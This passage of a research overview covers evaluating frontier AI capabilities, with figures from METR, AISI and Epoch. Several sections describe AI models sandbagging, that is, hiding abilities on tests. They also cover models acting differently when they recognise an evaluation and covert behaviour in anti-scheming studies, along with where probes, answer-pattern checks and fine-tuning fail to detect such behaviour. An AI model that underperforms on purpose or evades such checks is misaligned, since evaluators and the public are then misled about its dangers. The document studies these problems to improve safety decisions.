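Random guessing would have got two or three of the five models right on average. Before it had training access, the team was confident that only one of the models was fit to deploy, but that model was in fact a sandbagger.

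Reading transcripts and trying different prompts mostly misled the team. Some benign models improved more with a new prompt than one of the sandbaggers did. Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly flagged the broader of the two sandbaggers, but they also reacted to a benign model's habit of using double negatives. The team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

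Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the tested task recovered the full hidden performance of both sandbagging models. In one case, the researchers found this out only after the game, because the team had run out of time. Training the models not to refuse recovered none of it, so removing refusals does not by itself remove sandbagging.

However, fine-tuning also raised one benign model's score on a hard science test by 10 points. It raised one sandbagger's score on hacking tasks by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The gain from fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much a model was hiding, because training can also teach the model something new or bring out abilities it wasn't hiding but the test had missed.

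Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers focus on removing possible sandbagging, which is easier than proving that it happened. This is usually enough for a capability test, because a developer deciding on safeguards needs to know what the model can do and doesn't need to know why it first scored low. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one team of evaluators and two sandbagging models in the main game, both made from the same Llama model.

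### Warning signs and false alarms

Evaluators without access to a model's weights need checks that rely only on its answers. One comes from research on human exams, where a strange pattern of answers can be suspicious even if the total score is normal, as when somebody misses easy questions but gets hard ones right. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports a check of this kind on questions from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, with the threshold set so that it would flag 10% of 171 genuine models. The check caught 28 of 31 runs with targeted underperformance and 29 of 30 in which a trigger set off the underperformance, but only 11 of 31 in which the underperformance was uniform.

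The chance that an alarm is correct depends heavily on how common sandbagging is. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 sandbag on a test, and the check flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 9 models that are sandbagging and 99 that aren't, so an alarm is correct about 8% of the time. If 200 of the 1,000 sandbag, an alarm is correct about 69% of the time. Nobody knows the true share for frontier models, so an alarm from such a check is a reason to investigate further but can't settle whether a model is sandbagging.

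Asking the model takes even less effort. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked ordinary models 11 yes/no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three questions and Llama-3.1-8B on six. Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI gave no false confessions.

A score below chance would be more convincing. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses gets about 25 right, and it gets 12 or fewer only about once in a thousand tests. A model that reliably scores that low must know something about the answers to avoid them. But *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a pilot in which small models didn't show this pattern even when researchers told them to underperform. Llama-3-8B tended to choose answers by their position in the list. Shuffling the options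 can reveal that habit, though a model that is guessing might have it too.

### What fine-tuning can and cannot bound

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation that evaluators often treat as one. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI models that may not be trustworthy.

Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could get out of a model. A red team stands in for the attackers, so the estimate is sound if the team has more skill and labour than the attackers do. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. METR's search for spurious failures mostly serves this purpose.

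Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most the model itself might do in other situations, including abilities it didn't show in the test. Even a skilled red team of a hundred people may fail to get a sandbagging model to do something it would do unprompted after release.

Fine-tuning is the main tool for the second purpose, but Redwood gives several reasons why it may not establish an upper bound. The most ordinary is that people may not be able to demonstrate the best performance a model is capable of. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so training an agent to imitate people could make it worse. Reinforcement learning avoids imitation, but it works only if graders can recognise good work and the model tries good strategies often enough for training to strengthen them.

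The choice of training tasks also matters. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, fine-tunes on five and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one of the test tasks, the training may not change that behaviour. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues found that training on other tasks did not restore the performance of the model that sandbagged only on hacking. Training on the tested task itself avoids this problem but may teach the skill instead of revealing it.

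Redwood adds that demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few, and that training may penalize occasional underperformance too lightly to eliminate it. This kind of training may also be unable to draw out some abilities, such as learning on the job over a month, when developers can train the model only on much shorter tasks. Redwood also considers whether a model could interfere with its own training, but worries more about these more ordinary failures.

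An evaluator can instead argue that sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood suggests checking whether the model can work out that underperforming would be useful, whether its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and whether it does better on easy tasks than on hard ones, as models usually do. Redwood thought models at the time could barely reason about whether underperforming would be useful. Results from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, are a reason not to assume the same of current models.

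### When models recognise a test

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a study with OpenAI that tested several frontier models for covert behaviour, including sandbagging. The researchers never told the models to act covertly, but set up situations in which doing so would help the models reach a goal.

Researchers counted how often models mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being tested. OpenAI's o3 did this in 2.3% of samples and the smaller o4-mini in 0.9%. In a separate OpenAI training run aimed only at improving capabilities, the rate rose from 2.0% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one.

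Those rates cover only what models write down. To measure whether models can recognise a test when asked, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use to 12 models. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

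This measurement has its own elicitation problem. A set of questions chosen to suit one model understated other models' recognition by up to 0.08. All the judges also rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, so the mix of transcripts could change the ranking. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that apparent recognition in 37 open models mostly tracked the format of the benchmark. A model that labels every multiple-choice question a test may be right without understanding much about its situation.

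A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it, and could even work harder, as a student may when an exam counts. There is some evidence that recognition changes behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert behaviour became more common when researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning, and less common when they added them. But this result concerns what a model chooses to do, and is little evidence of how well it can do a task. The effect may also not hold for all models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open models. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found effects on safety behaviour that differed between models in size and direction.

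To test whether a model sandbags when it recognizes a test, an evaluator would have to give it equally hard tasks with and without signs of a test, and compare the scores. Le and colleagues found a clear gap in a small model they had trained to fail whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. Its accuracy was 85% without such a hint and 4% with one. A gap of a few points in a frontier model would be much harder to interpret, because making a task look realistic often also makes it longer or messier.

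### The case for ordinary explanations

A sceptic would say that most low scores have nothing to do with sandbagging. METR, AISI and OpenAI found spurious failures, stock refusals and faulty tests, which can all be explained without it.

The blind test also shows how easily a search for sandbagging can make benign models look suspicious. One benign model was a small Llama with inactive layers added to make it look bigger. The evaluators expected a model of its apparent size to do better, and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. An AI tool that read the transcripts of another benign model flagged the model's score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was so close to half.

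The sceptic is probably right about most low scores, but a long list of ordinary faults can't show that sandbagging is rare. Broken tools and refusals leave traces that evaluators can find, while successful sandbagging might leave none. Taylor and colleagues think that current models would probably reveal their sandbagging at least some of the time unless they had been trained to underperform, but they offer no strong assurance of this.

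Evaluators who can fine-tune the model on good demonstrations can often make progress without settling this dispute, because the same training can bring out abilities hidden by either cause. The dispute matters more for outside evaluators who aren't allowed to train the model, and for open-ended work such as research, where it may be impossible to write a demonstration good enough to train on.

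## Why a later test finds more, and whether it could have been foreseen

Even after evaluators have checked the tasks, fixed the tools and found no sign that the model is holding back, a later test can give a higher score than the first. The increase can come from better elicitation, a newer checkpoint, different tasks or a different analysis of the runs. Better elicitation reveals something the model could already do, a newer checkpoint may be more capable, and a new analysis changes only the score.

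### Changing one thing at a time

If the model and the protocol have both changed, the evaluator needs two more sets of runs, the old model under the new protocol and the new model under the old one. Here is an invented example:

| | Old protocol | New protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 30% | 45% |
| New checkpoint | 40% | 65% |

Readers would usually see only the old checkpoint's 30% under the old protocol and the new checkpoint's 65% under the new one. But the old checkpoint scores 45% under the new protocol, so the first test understated its capability by at least 15 points. The new checkpoint is also better, by 10 points under the old protocol and 20 under the new one.

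The two changes bring 15 and 10 points separately but 35 together. The other 10 points are an interaction:

65 − 45 − 40 + 30 = 10

Suppose an old checkpoint scores 30% under an old test protocol, and a new checkpoint scores 65% under a new protocol. The old checkpoint would score 45% under the new protocol, and the new checkpoint would score 40% under the old one. Changing only the protocol therefore adds 15 points, and changing only the checkpoint adds 10. The other 10 points of the 35-point gain appear only when both change, perhaps because the new checkpoint uses a new tool better than the old one does. An evaluator who runs only one of these two additional tests will misattribute those 10 points. The new checkpoint seems to account for 20 of the 35 points if the evaluator has only the 45% result, but for 10 if the evaluator has only the 40% result.

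An interaction is hard to measure because it combines four noisy scores, while a simple difference combines two. If the scores are independent and about equally noisy, measuring an interaction as precisely as a simple difference takes twice as many runs per score, and therefore four times as many runs in total.

If the tasks and the analysis have changed as well, there are sixteen combinations, but the evaluator rarely has to run them all. Applying the new analysis to the old runs takes almost no effort. If the two task sets overlap, comparing scores on the shared tasks takes only slightly more. The evaluator needs new runs only for what these two steps leave unresolved.

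An old model may no longer be available for retesting. When METR updated its time horizons in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier series, partly because some were no longer public. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that it tested two models, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks shortly before they became unavailable, but only with its old testing software. Nobody outside the developer can now run those two models with the new software.

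### The two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It didn't complete AISI's other simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which targets an industrial control system. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the model had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

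Going from 3 to 6 looks like a doubling, but ten attempts is a small sample. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the checkpoints are equally good. There were 9 successes in 20 attempts. If chance alone decided which attempts succeeded, the probability that the first checkpoint got 3 or fewer of the 9 is

[C(10,3)·C(10,6) + C(10,2)·C(10,7) + C(10,1)·C(10,8) + C(10,0)·C(10,9)] / C(20,9) = 31,060 / 167,960 ≈ 0.185

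where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A gap in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the p-value is twice this, about 0.37. Two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least this much in more than a third of such comparisons.

That doesn't show the checkpoints are equally good. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting only complete runs also discards information, because a run that stops at step 31 counts the same as one that stops at step 3. Comparing the number of steps completed in each run would be more sensitive.

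The Cooling Tower results point the same way but are also weak evidence. If the first checkpoint failed all of ten attempts, the p-value for 0 successes against 3 is about 0.21. Combining the results from the two ranges by a standard method gives a p-value of about 0.10, even if we generously assume that the newer checkpoint could only be better.

Other tests provide better evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. It finds the early checkpoint very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the later checkpoint much stronger and about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). The index includes AISI's ranges, so it isn't fully independent of the counts above, but large jumps on several other benchmarks also raised the later checkpoint's score. The later checkpoint is probably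 better, then, but nobody could have known that from AISI's two counts alone.

Epoch AI identifies the stronger checkpoint as the one Anthropic gave on 7 April to the companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. Outside companies therefore already had the stronger version when AISI published its results for the weaker one, and the higher score in May doesn't mean that the model improved after its launch.

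Many people compared GPT-5.5 with "Mythos Preview" without saying which version they meant. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which tied the first checkpoint but was behind the second. Labeling the checkpoints would have prevented much of this confusion. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists its measurement under "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", and McFadyen and colleagues specify that their hacking data come from the newer checkpoint.

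In April, AISI expected the model's scores to keep rising with larger token budgets. That may well be true, but the improvement AISI reported a month later was measured on a different checkpoint, so it doesn't confirm the prediction.

### METR's revised time horizons

METR's revisions show how much a result can change when the model stays the same. In December 2025, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*). METR doubted that the upper end reflected the model's real ability, because its test suite had too few long tasks to set a convincing limit.

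In January, the estimate for the same model rose by 11% to 5 hours 20 minutes. The interval narrowed to between about 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 10 minutes, mostly because METR had increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had measured how long people need for only five of those 31 tasks and used estimates for the rest.

METR had enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, which AISI developed. It published estimates for Opus 4.5 with three of the four combinations of suite and software: 289 minutes for the old suite with Vivaria, 270 for the old suite with Inspect, and 320 for the new suite with Inspect. The change of software therefore seems to have lowered the estimate by 19 minutes, and the change of tasks to have raised it by 50.

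For OpenAI's o3, METR published all four:

| | Old tasks | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Inspect | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new suite raised o3's horizon by 22 minutes with Vivaria and by 41 with Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 16 minutes on the old suite and raised it by 3 on the new one. The intervals around the four figures overlap heavily, so much of the variation could be noise. But METR also compared o3's scores task by task on the old suite and found that they were significantly higher with Vivaria. METR concluded that the revisions came mainly from the new tasks and run-to-run noise, and that the software mattered much less.

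The revisions were larger for some other models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated pace of progress increased. For models released since 2023, the doubling time shortened from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth from about 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold.

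#### The March correction

In March 2026, METR lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% without retesting them. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the mistake behind the change. METR's software was supposed to choose the logistic curve that best fits each model's results. But it also applied a penalty that grew with the square of the curve's slope, so it chose curves that were slightly too shallow.

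The strongest models succeed on most of the suite, so their 50% point lies near the long end of the suite, where few tasks constrain the curve. A curve that falls too slowly drops below 80% too early and reaches 50% too late, which makes the 80% horizon too short and the 50% horizon too long. The correction therefore lowered the 50% horizons of the strongest models and generally raised 80% horizons.

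Even after the correction, models' occasional failures on tasks that should be trivial make the curve shallower. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

The original results for Opus 4.5 show the shallow slope. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 80% horizon as 27 minutes, less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. A scaffold that stopped a model from failing trivial tasks could therefore raise its 80% horizon and lower its 50% horizon, and two later testers could disagree about whether it had helped.

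The choice of tasks matters even more for the strongest models. Opus 4.6's horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had made public. Almost all of the difference came from a few AI research tasks where the model has to make a program perform as well as possible, which Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at. METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the public tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

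METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. The 14.5 hours is probably the estimate before the correction. If so, the correction lowered it by about 17%.

Errors in the human times are another likely source of bias. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are therefore more likely to have had their lengths overestimated. One method of removing this noise cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR puts little trust in the exact figure.

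Most of METR's alternative analyses lowered the 50% horizons of recent models but kept them within the published intervals. Comparing two horizons can mislead unless they come from the same version of the suite and the same analysis. For example, GPT-5 seems to have improved by half between August 2025 and January 2026, although only the measurement had changed.

### How people discover late-appearing capabilities

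The most systematic way to learn whether later tests find more is to re-test old models on a schedule. Scheduled tests also include cases where nothing has changed, which evaluators would miss if they re-tested only when somebody expected an improvement. METR's January update is the closest example, although it was a single revision of the whole series and mostly revealed changes in the measurement.

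Re-testing is slow, which limits how much it can find. A METR measurement requires six runs per task, or more than 1,000 runs in all, and usually takes at least one or two weeks. In May 2026, METR still had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Repeating every old measurement with every new scaffold would take far more work.

Researchers who invent a scaffold need an existing model to try it on, so they often discover new abilities in old models by accident. For example, LATS, a scaffold from 2023, lets a model try several approaches to a problem, test its code, reflect on its failures and continue from the most promising attempt. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a programming benchmark, although GPT-4 had probably used about ten times as much training compute. LATS needed about 80 times as much computation per problem, so GPT-3.5 was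 not a cheap substitute for GPT-4.

Public benchmarks and competitions get more people to try. For example, Nvidia built the harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3. A bounty can attract people who wouldn't otherwise take part. But organisers can't safely run an open contest on the most dangerous skills, such as making a biological weapon, where a missed ability matters most. An unclaimed prize is also hard to interpret if nobody knows how many people seriously tried to win it.

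#### Discoveries in ordinary use

Project Glasswing is the best-documented case of people finding out what a model can do by using it. Epoch AI counted the serious software vulnerabilities that 21 organisations recorded in the public register. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The counts will probably rise further, since vulnerabilities take time to appear in the register. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks.

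The search may have found more because Mythos Preview is far better at finding vulnerabilities than earlier models, but spending also rose sharply, as the programme offered up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. There are results for an old model with a small budget and a new model with a large one, but nobody has published results for an old model with a large budget or a new model with a small one.

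AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased. If so, people discovered this ability in older models only because a newer model had already found the flaws. But a model that recognises a flaw in a passage somebody has selected might never find it among millions of lines of code.

The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it before they got access to Mythos Preview, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. That is plausible, but curl may also have had so few vulnerabilities left that even a much better tool would have found little. To measure the improvement, somebody would have to run an older model and Mythos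 Preview on the same code with the same budget, preferably on code with known vulnerabilities.

User reports also omit the number of attempts, so a hundred reported vulnerabilities could come from a thousand searches or a million. Incident reports have the same weakness, and they usually arrive only after something has gone wrong. Still, they can reveal abilities that nobody had thought to test, which a scheduled re-test would find only if its tasks happened to require them.

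### Measuring later gains in training compute

A developer who wants to allow for later gains has to estimate their size in advance. It is hard to generalise from past gains, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten on a hacking test may be very different improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

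CEG = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train a model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that does equally well without the improvement. If a new prompt makes a model perform like one trained with five times as much compute, the gain is 5.

For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a fairly small model, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On some tests it beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training compute. The 20-fold figure is a lower bound because an even larger model might also have lost to Toolformer.

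Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for a range of techniques from published results. Most of the gains were above 5, and some were above 20:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training (share of original compute) | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
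| Reasoning step by step | over 9 on several tests | none | about 10 times |
| LATS | over 10 on programming | none | about 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on mathematics | about 0.05% | about 200 times |

The low cost of fine-tuning matters most for safety. In 2023, only a few companies could afford to train a model with 20 times as much compute as GPT-3, but many more people could fine-tune a model for a thousandth of its original training cost. This wide access also makes later gains harder to foresee, because the developer doesn't know who will try what.

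#### From a gain to a forecast

In one of the studies that Davidson and colleagues used, a model with 200 times as much training compute as another scored 72% on a mathematics test instead of 52%. A better way of training the answer-checker raised the smaller model's score by 8 points. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, those 8 points are worth

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

or about eight times the training compute.

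The same relationship can be used in reverse to forecast score increases. On that test, a gain of 5 would add about 6 points and a gain of 20 about 11, so a developer who expected later techniques to bring a gain of 20 would need a safety margin of about 11 points.

This forecast relies on several doubtful assumptions. Researchers tend to publish results from the benchmarks where their technique works best, so published gains are probably larger than typical ones. The gains also vary widely between tasks. Including solved examples in the prompt gave a gain of more than a factor of 26 on one test but only about 2 on two others. The comparisons often used large models that hadn't been trained efficiently, which makes the techniques look better than they are. Davidson and colleagues found a smaller gain from step-by-step reasoning when they recalculated it using newer models.

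The effect of combining techniques is even less clear. If gains of 5 and 20 were independent, they would multiply to 100. But the two techniques may fix the same failures, and then the second adds little. One of the surveyed studies fine-tuned a model on carefully cleaned scientific papers, for an estimated gain of 5 on each of two tests. Letting the model answer many times and submit its most common answer raised the total to only 6 on one test, but to 12 on the other. On a harder mathematics test, the same calculation gave a combined gain of 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible.

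The unit also cannot be applied where a forecast would be most useful. If connecting software lets a model operate laboratory equipment, and no amount of extra training would let the model do so without that software, there is no C′ to calculate. The same is true of many agent scaffolds.

The survey is also from 2023, and developers have since trained models to reason step by step without a special prompt. The first test of a current model already includes any gain from this training, so a forecaster can't count it again as a later gain. Techniques not yet invented could add more or less than past ones did.

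### How well the forecasts have done

Researchers have made a few attempts to turn such estimates into forecasts. METR published a short outline of quantitative research that could help developers decide how large a safety margin to leave for later improvements. Eli and Joel tried to predict the gains in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, but they warned that their work contained a lot of guesswork and was meant as background for future experiments. Neither they nor Davidson and colleagues ran any experiments. A developer who bases a safety margin on this early work is relying on a plausible idea that nobody had yet tested.

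Another approach tries to predict rare successes from a small sample. Suppose an evaluator estimates how likely a model is to give a dangerous answer to each of 1,000 different prompts. The highest probability is typically 1 in 100,000 among 10 of the prompts, 1 in 10,000 among 100, and 1 in 1,000 among all 1,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 prompts would draw a dangerous answer about one time in ten. The evaluator would then have good reason to worry about a widely used model, even though trying each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably have produced no dangerous answers.

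This forecast works only if later prompts resemble the sampled ones. A new scaffold could change every probability at once, and attackers don't choose prompts at random. The forecast covers only what more use will reveal under the same protocol, so it misses most gains from better elicitation. Predicting success at large token budgets from runs with small ones has a similar weakness, since Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which new tasks a model would solve.

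Forecasters have a longer record of extrapolating from one model to the next, and recent results have mostly exceeded their trends. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the trend that AISI had estimated a few months earlier. On Epoch AI's hacking index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of one to five months. But these trends don't predict how much more people will get out of a model that already exists, so a developer could forecast its next model accurately and still badly underestimate what users will do with the current one.

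A proper check would be fairly simple to design. At release, the forecaster would write down an 80% interval for the score the same checkpoint will reach on the same tasks in a year, with the best scaffold then available and an agreed budget. A separate team would run the test a year later. If the intervals are well calibrated, about eight out of ten should contain the result, and there is only about a 3% chance that five or fewer will. Ten such forecasts would be enough to expose serious overconfidence, provided developers keep the old checkpoints available to test.

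## What a conflicting or late result should change in a safety decision

A developer has to choose a model's safeguards before anyone knows what further capabilities people will draw out of it. The evidence at that point is often mixed, with one test showing a dangerous capability and another failing to find it. The choice then depends on where the developer puts the burden of proof. It can treat the capability as present until tests rule it out, or leave the extra safeguards off until somebody shows that the capability exists.

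One reason to assume the danger is real is that a model's failure on a test proves little about what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) often rely on two premises: that a model can't do harm with an ability it didn't show in tests, and that evaluators will see milder "precursor" abilities before dangerous ones appear. The first premise can fail if a better scaffold brings out an ability the tests missed. The second fails if the precursor and the dangerous ability appear together, or if both appear between two scheduled tests. A developer who waits for a positive result may therefore get it too late to prepare.

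One objection is that nobody can meet this demand. If tests can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do, as Barnett and Thiergart themselves argue, then "until ruled out" could mean forever, and every new model would get the same restrictions whatever its results. Those restrictions also hinder legitimate work, since a filter that blocks hacking help will also block some of the people who defend hospital networks. A precautionary rating can also weaken a company's incentive to measure, because once it has applied the safeguards, it has less to learn from another month of testing.

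### The cost of each mistake

A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let p be the chance that the model is over the threshold, D the cost of a missed danger, and N the cost of needless safeguards. Assume that the safeguards work, and leave out their cost when the model does need them. Then

expected cost of waiting for proof = p × D

expected cost of adding safeguards now = (1 − p) × N

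Adding safeguards has the lower expected loss whenever p, the probability that the danger is real, is above N / (N + D), where N is the loss from needless safeguards and D is the loss from a missed danger. With invented values of 10 for N and 200 for D, the threshold is 10/210, or about 4.8%.

| Chance that the model is over the threshold | Cost of waiting | Cost of safeguards now | Cheaper choice |
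|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 9.8 | wait |
| 5% | 10 | 9.5 | safeguards, barely |
| 20% | 40 | 8 | safeguards |
| 60% | 120 | 4 | safeguards |

Two people who agree on p, the probability that the model is dangerous, can still disagree about the safeguards. Someone who thinks needless safeguards are as bad as a missed danger would wait until p passed 50% before applying them.

A failed test should lower p, but by how much depends on the elicitation. Suppose the chance is 20% before testing, and a careless test would find the ability only half the time if the model had it. If the test finds nothing, the chance becomes

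0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

and safeguards are still cheaper. A thorough test that would find the ability 90% of the time brings the chance down to 2.4%, and the developer can reasonably leave the safeguards off. So people who dislike precaution have as much reason to want good elicitation as people who favour it.

This stops working if the possible harm is very large. If D is 2,000 instead of 200, the break-even point is 0.5%, and even the thorough test isn't enough. The 90% is also a guess. If the model sandbagged, the true figure would be lower and no one would notice.

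### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI has often taken precautions before it had proof that they were needed. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It chose this level, which is below Critical in its framework, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same with GPT-5 the next month. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, also as a precaution.

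A company can be cautious in one area and demand evidence in another. OpenAI did not rate GPT-5 High in cybersecurity, and soon afterwards XBOW claimed that hacking performance had doubled. XBOW didn't show that GPT-5 had reached the High level, but whether its claim was right would have mattered much less if OpenAI had already applied the safeguards for that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it rated the model Critical. A developer that tightens its controls on suspicion has little left to change when the firm rating comes. Waiting for proof in this case would have delayed those controls by 25 days, while the developer's own staff could already use the model.

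Precautionary ratings make the public record harder to interpret, because a High rating can mean either that the developer found the capability or that it couldn't rule the capability out. Someone who assumes every High rating reflects a capability that was found will overestimate what the older models could do, and so underestimate how much the newer ones have improved. Developers can prevent this by stating which kind of rating they gave, as OpenAI did in these cases.

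### Anthropic, METR and the pace of AI research

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in the autumn of 2026 its published findings seemed to conflict with METR's. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is progress at twice the baseline pace, which counts only if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling and the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

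Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. On 22 September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety report that accompanies a new model) found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. According to the blogger thezvi, that card estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

METR published its own assessment on 5 November. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to scores of unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and about 15 interviews with key staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

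The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

#### Different models and different causes

The two estimates differ partly because they include different models. Anthropic published a figure of 1.7 in the September card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three unreleased models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October. The September card could not have reflected a model that was still in training.

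The findings also differ because the Opus 5.5 card was about a doubling attributable to AI, while METR's headline figure is the whole acceleration, whatever caused it. METR's best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of that acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI's share of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7. METR's central figures therefore imply that AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. But Anthropic's policy requires only that AI plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and 80% is surely substantial.

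METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, with AI becoming the main one later.

#### Different baselines

The size of a speed-up also depends on the baseline period. Infobae reports that METR warned growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster. Anthropic's policy guards against this by also requiring a comparison with the fastest extended progress the company has seen without significant help from AI. If that progress was, for example, 30% faster than METR's baseline, a speed-up of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

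Other choices lower the figure too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and between 1.1 and 2.9 across different methods of analysis. To explain the 1.4, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

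The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, but in a different way. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord objects that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability. If Mythos was such a jump, the trend around it is less steep. Rodriguez considers this a fair point about the scores, but cites the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted.

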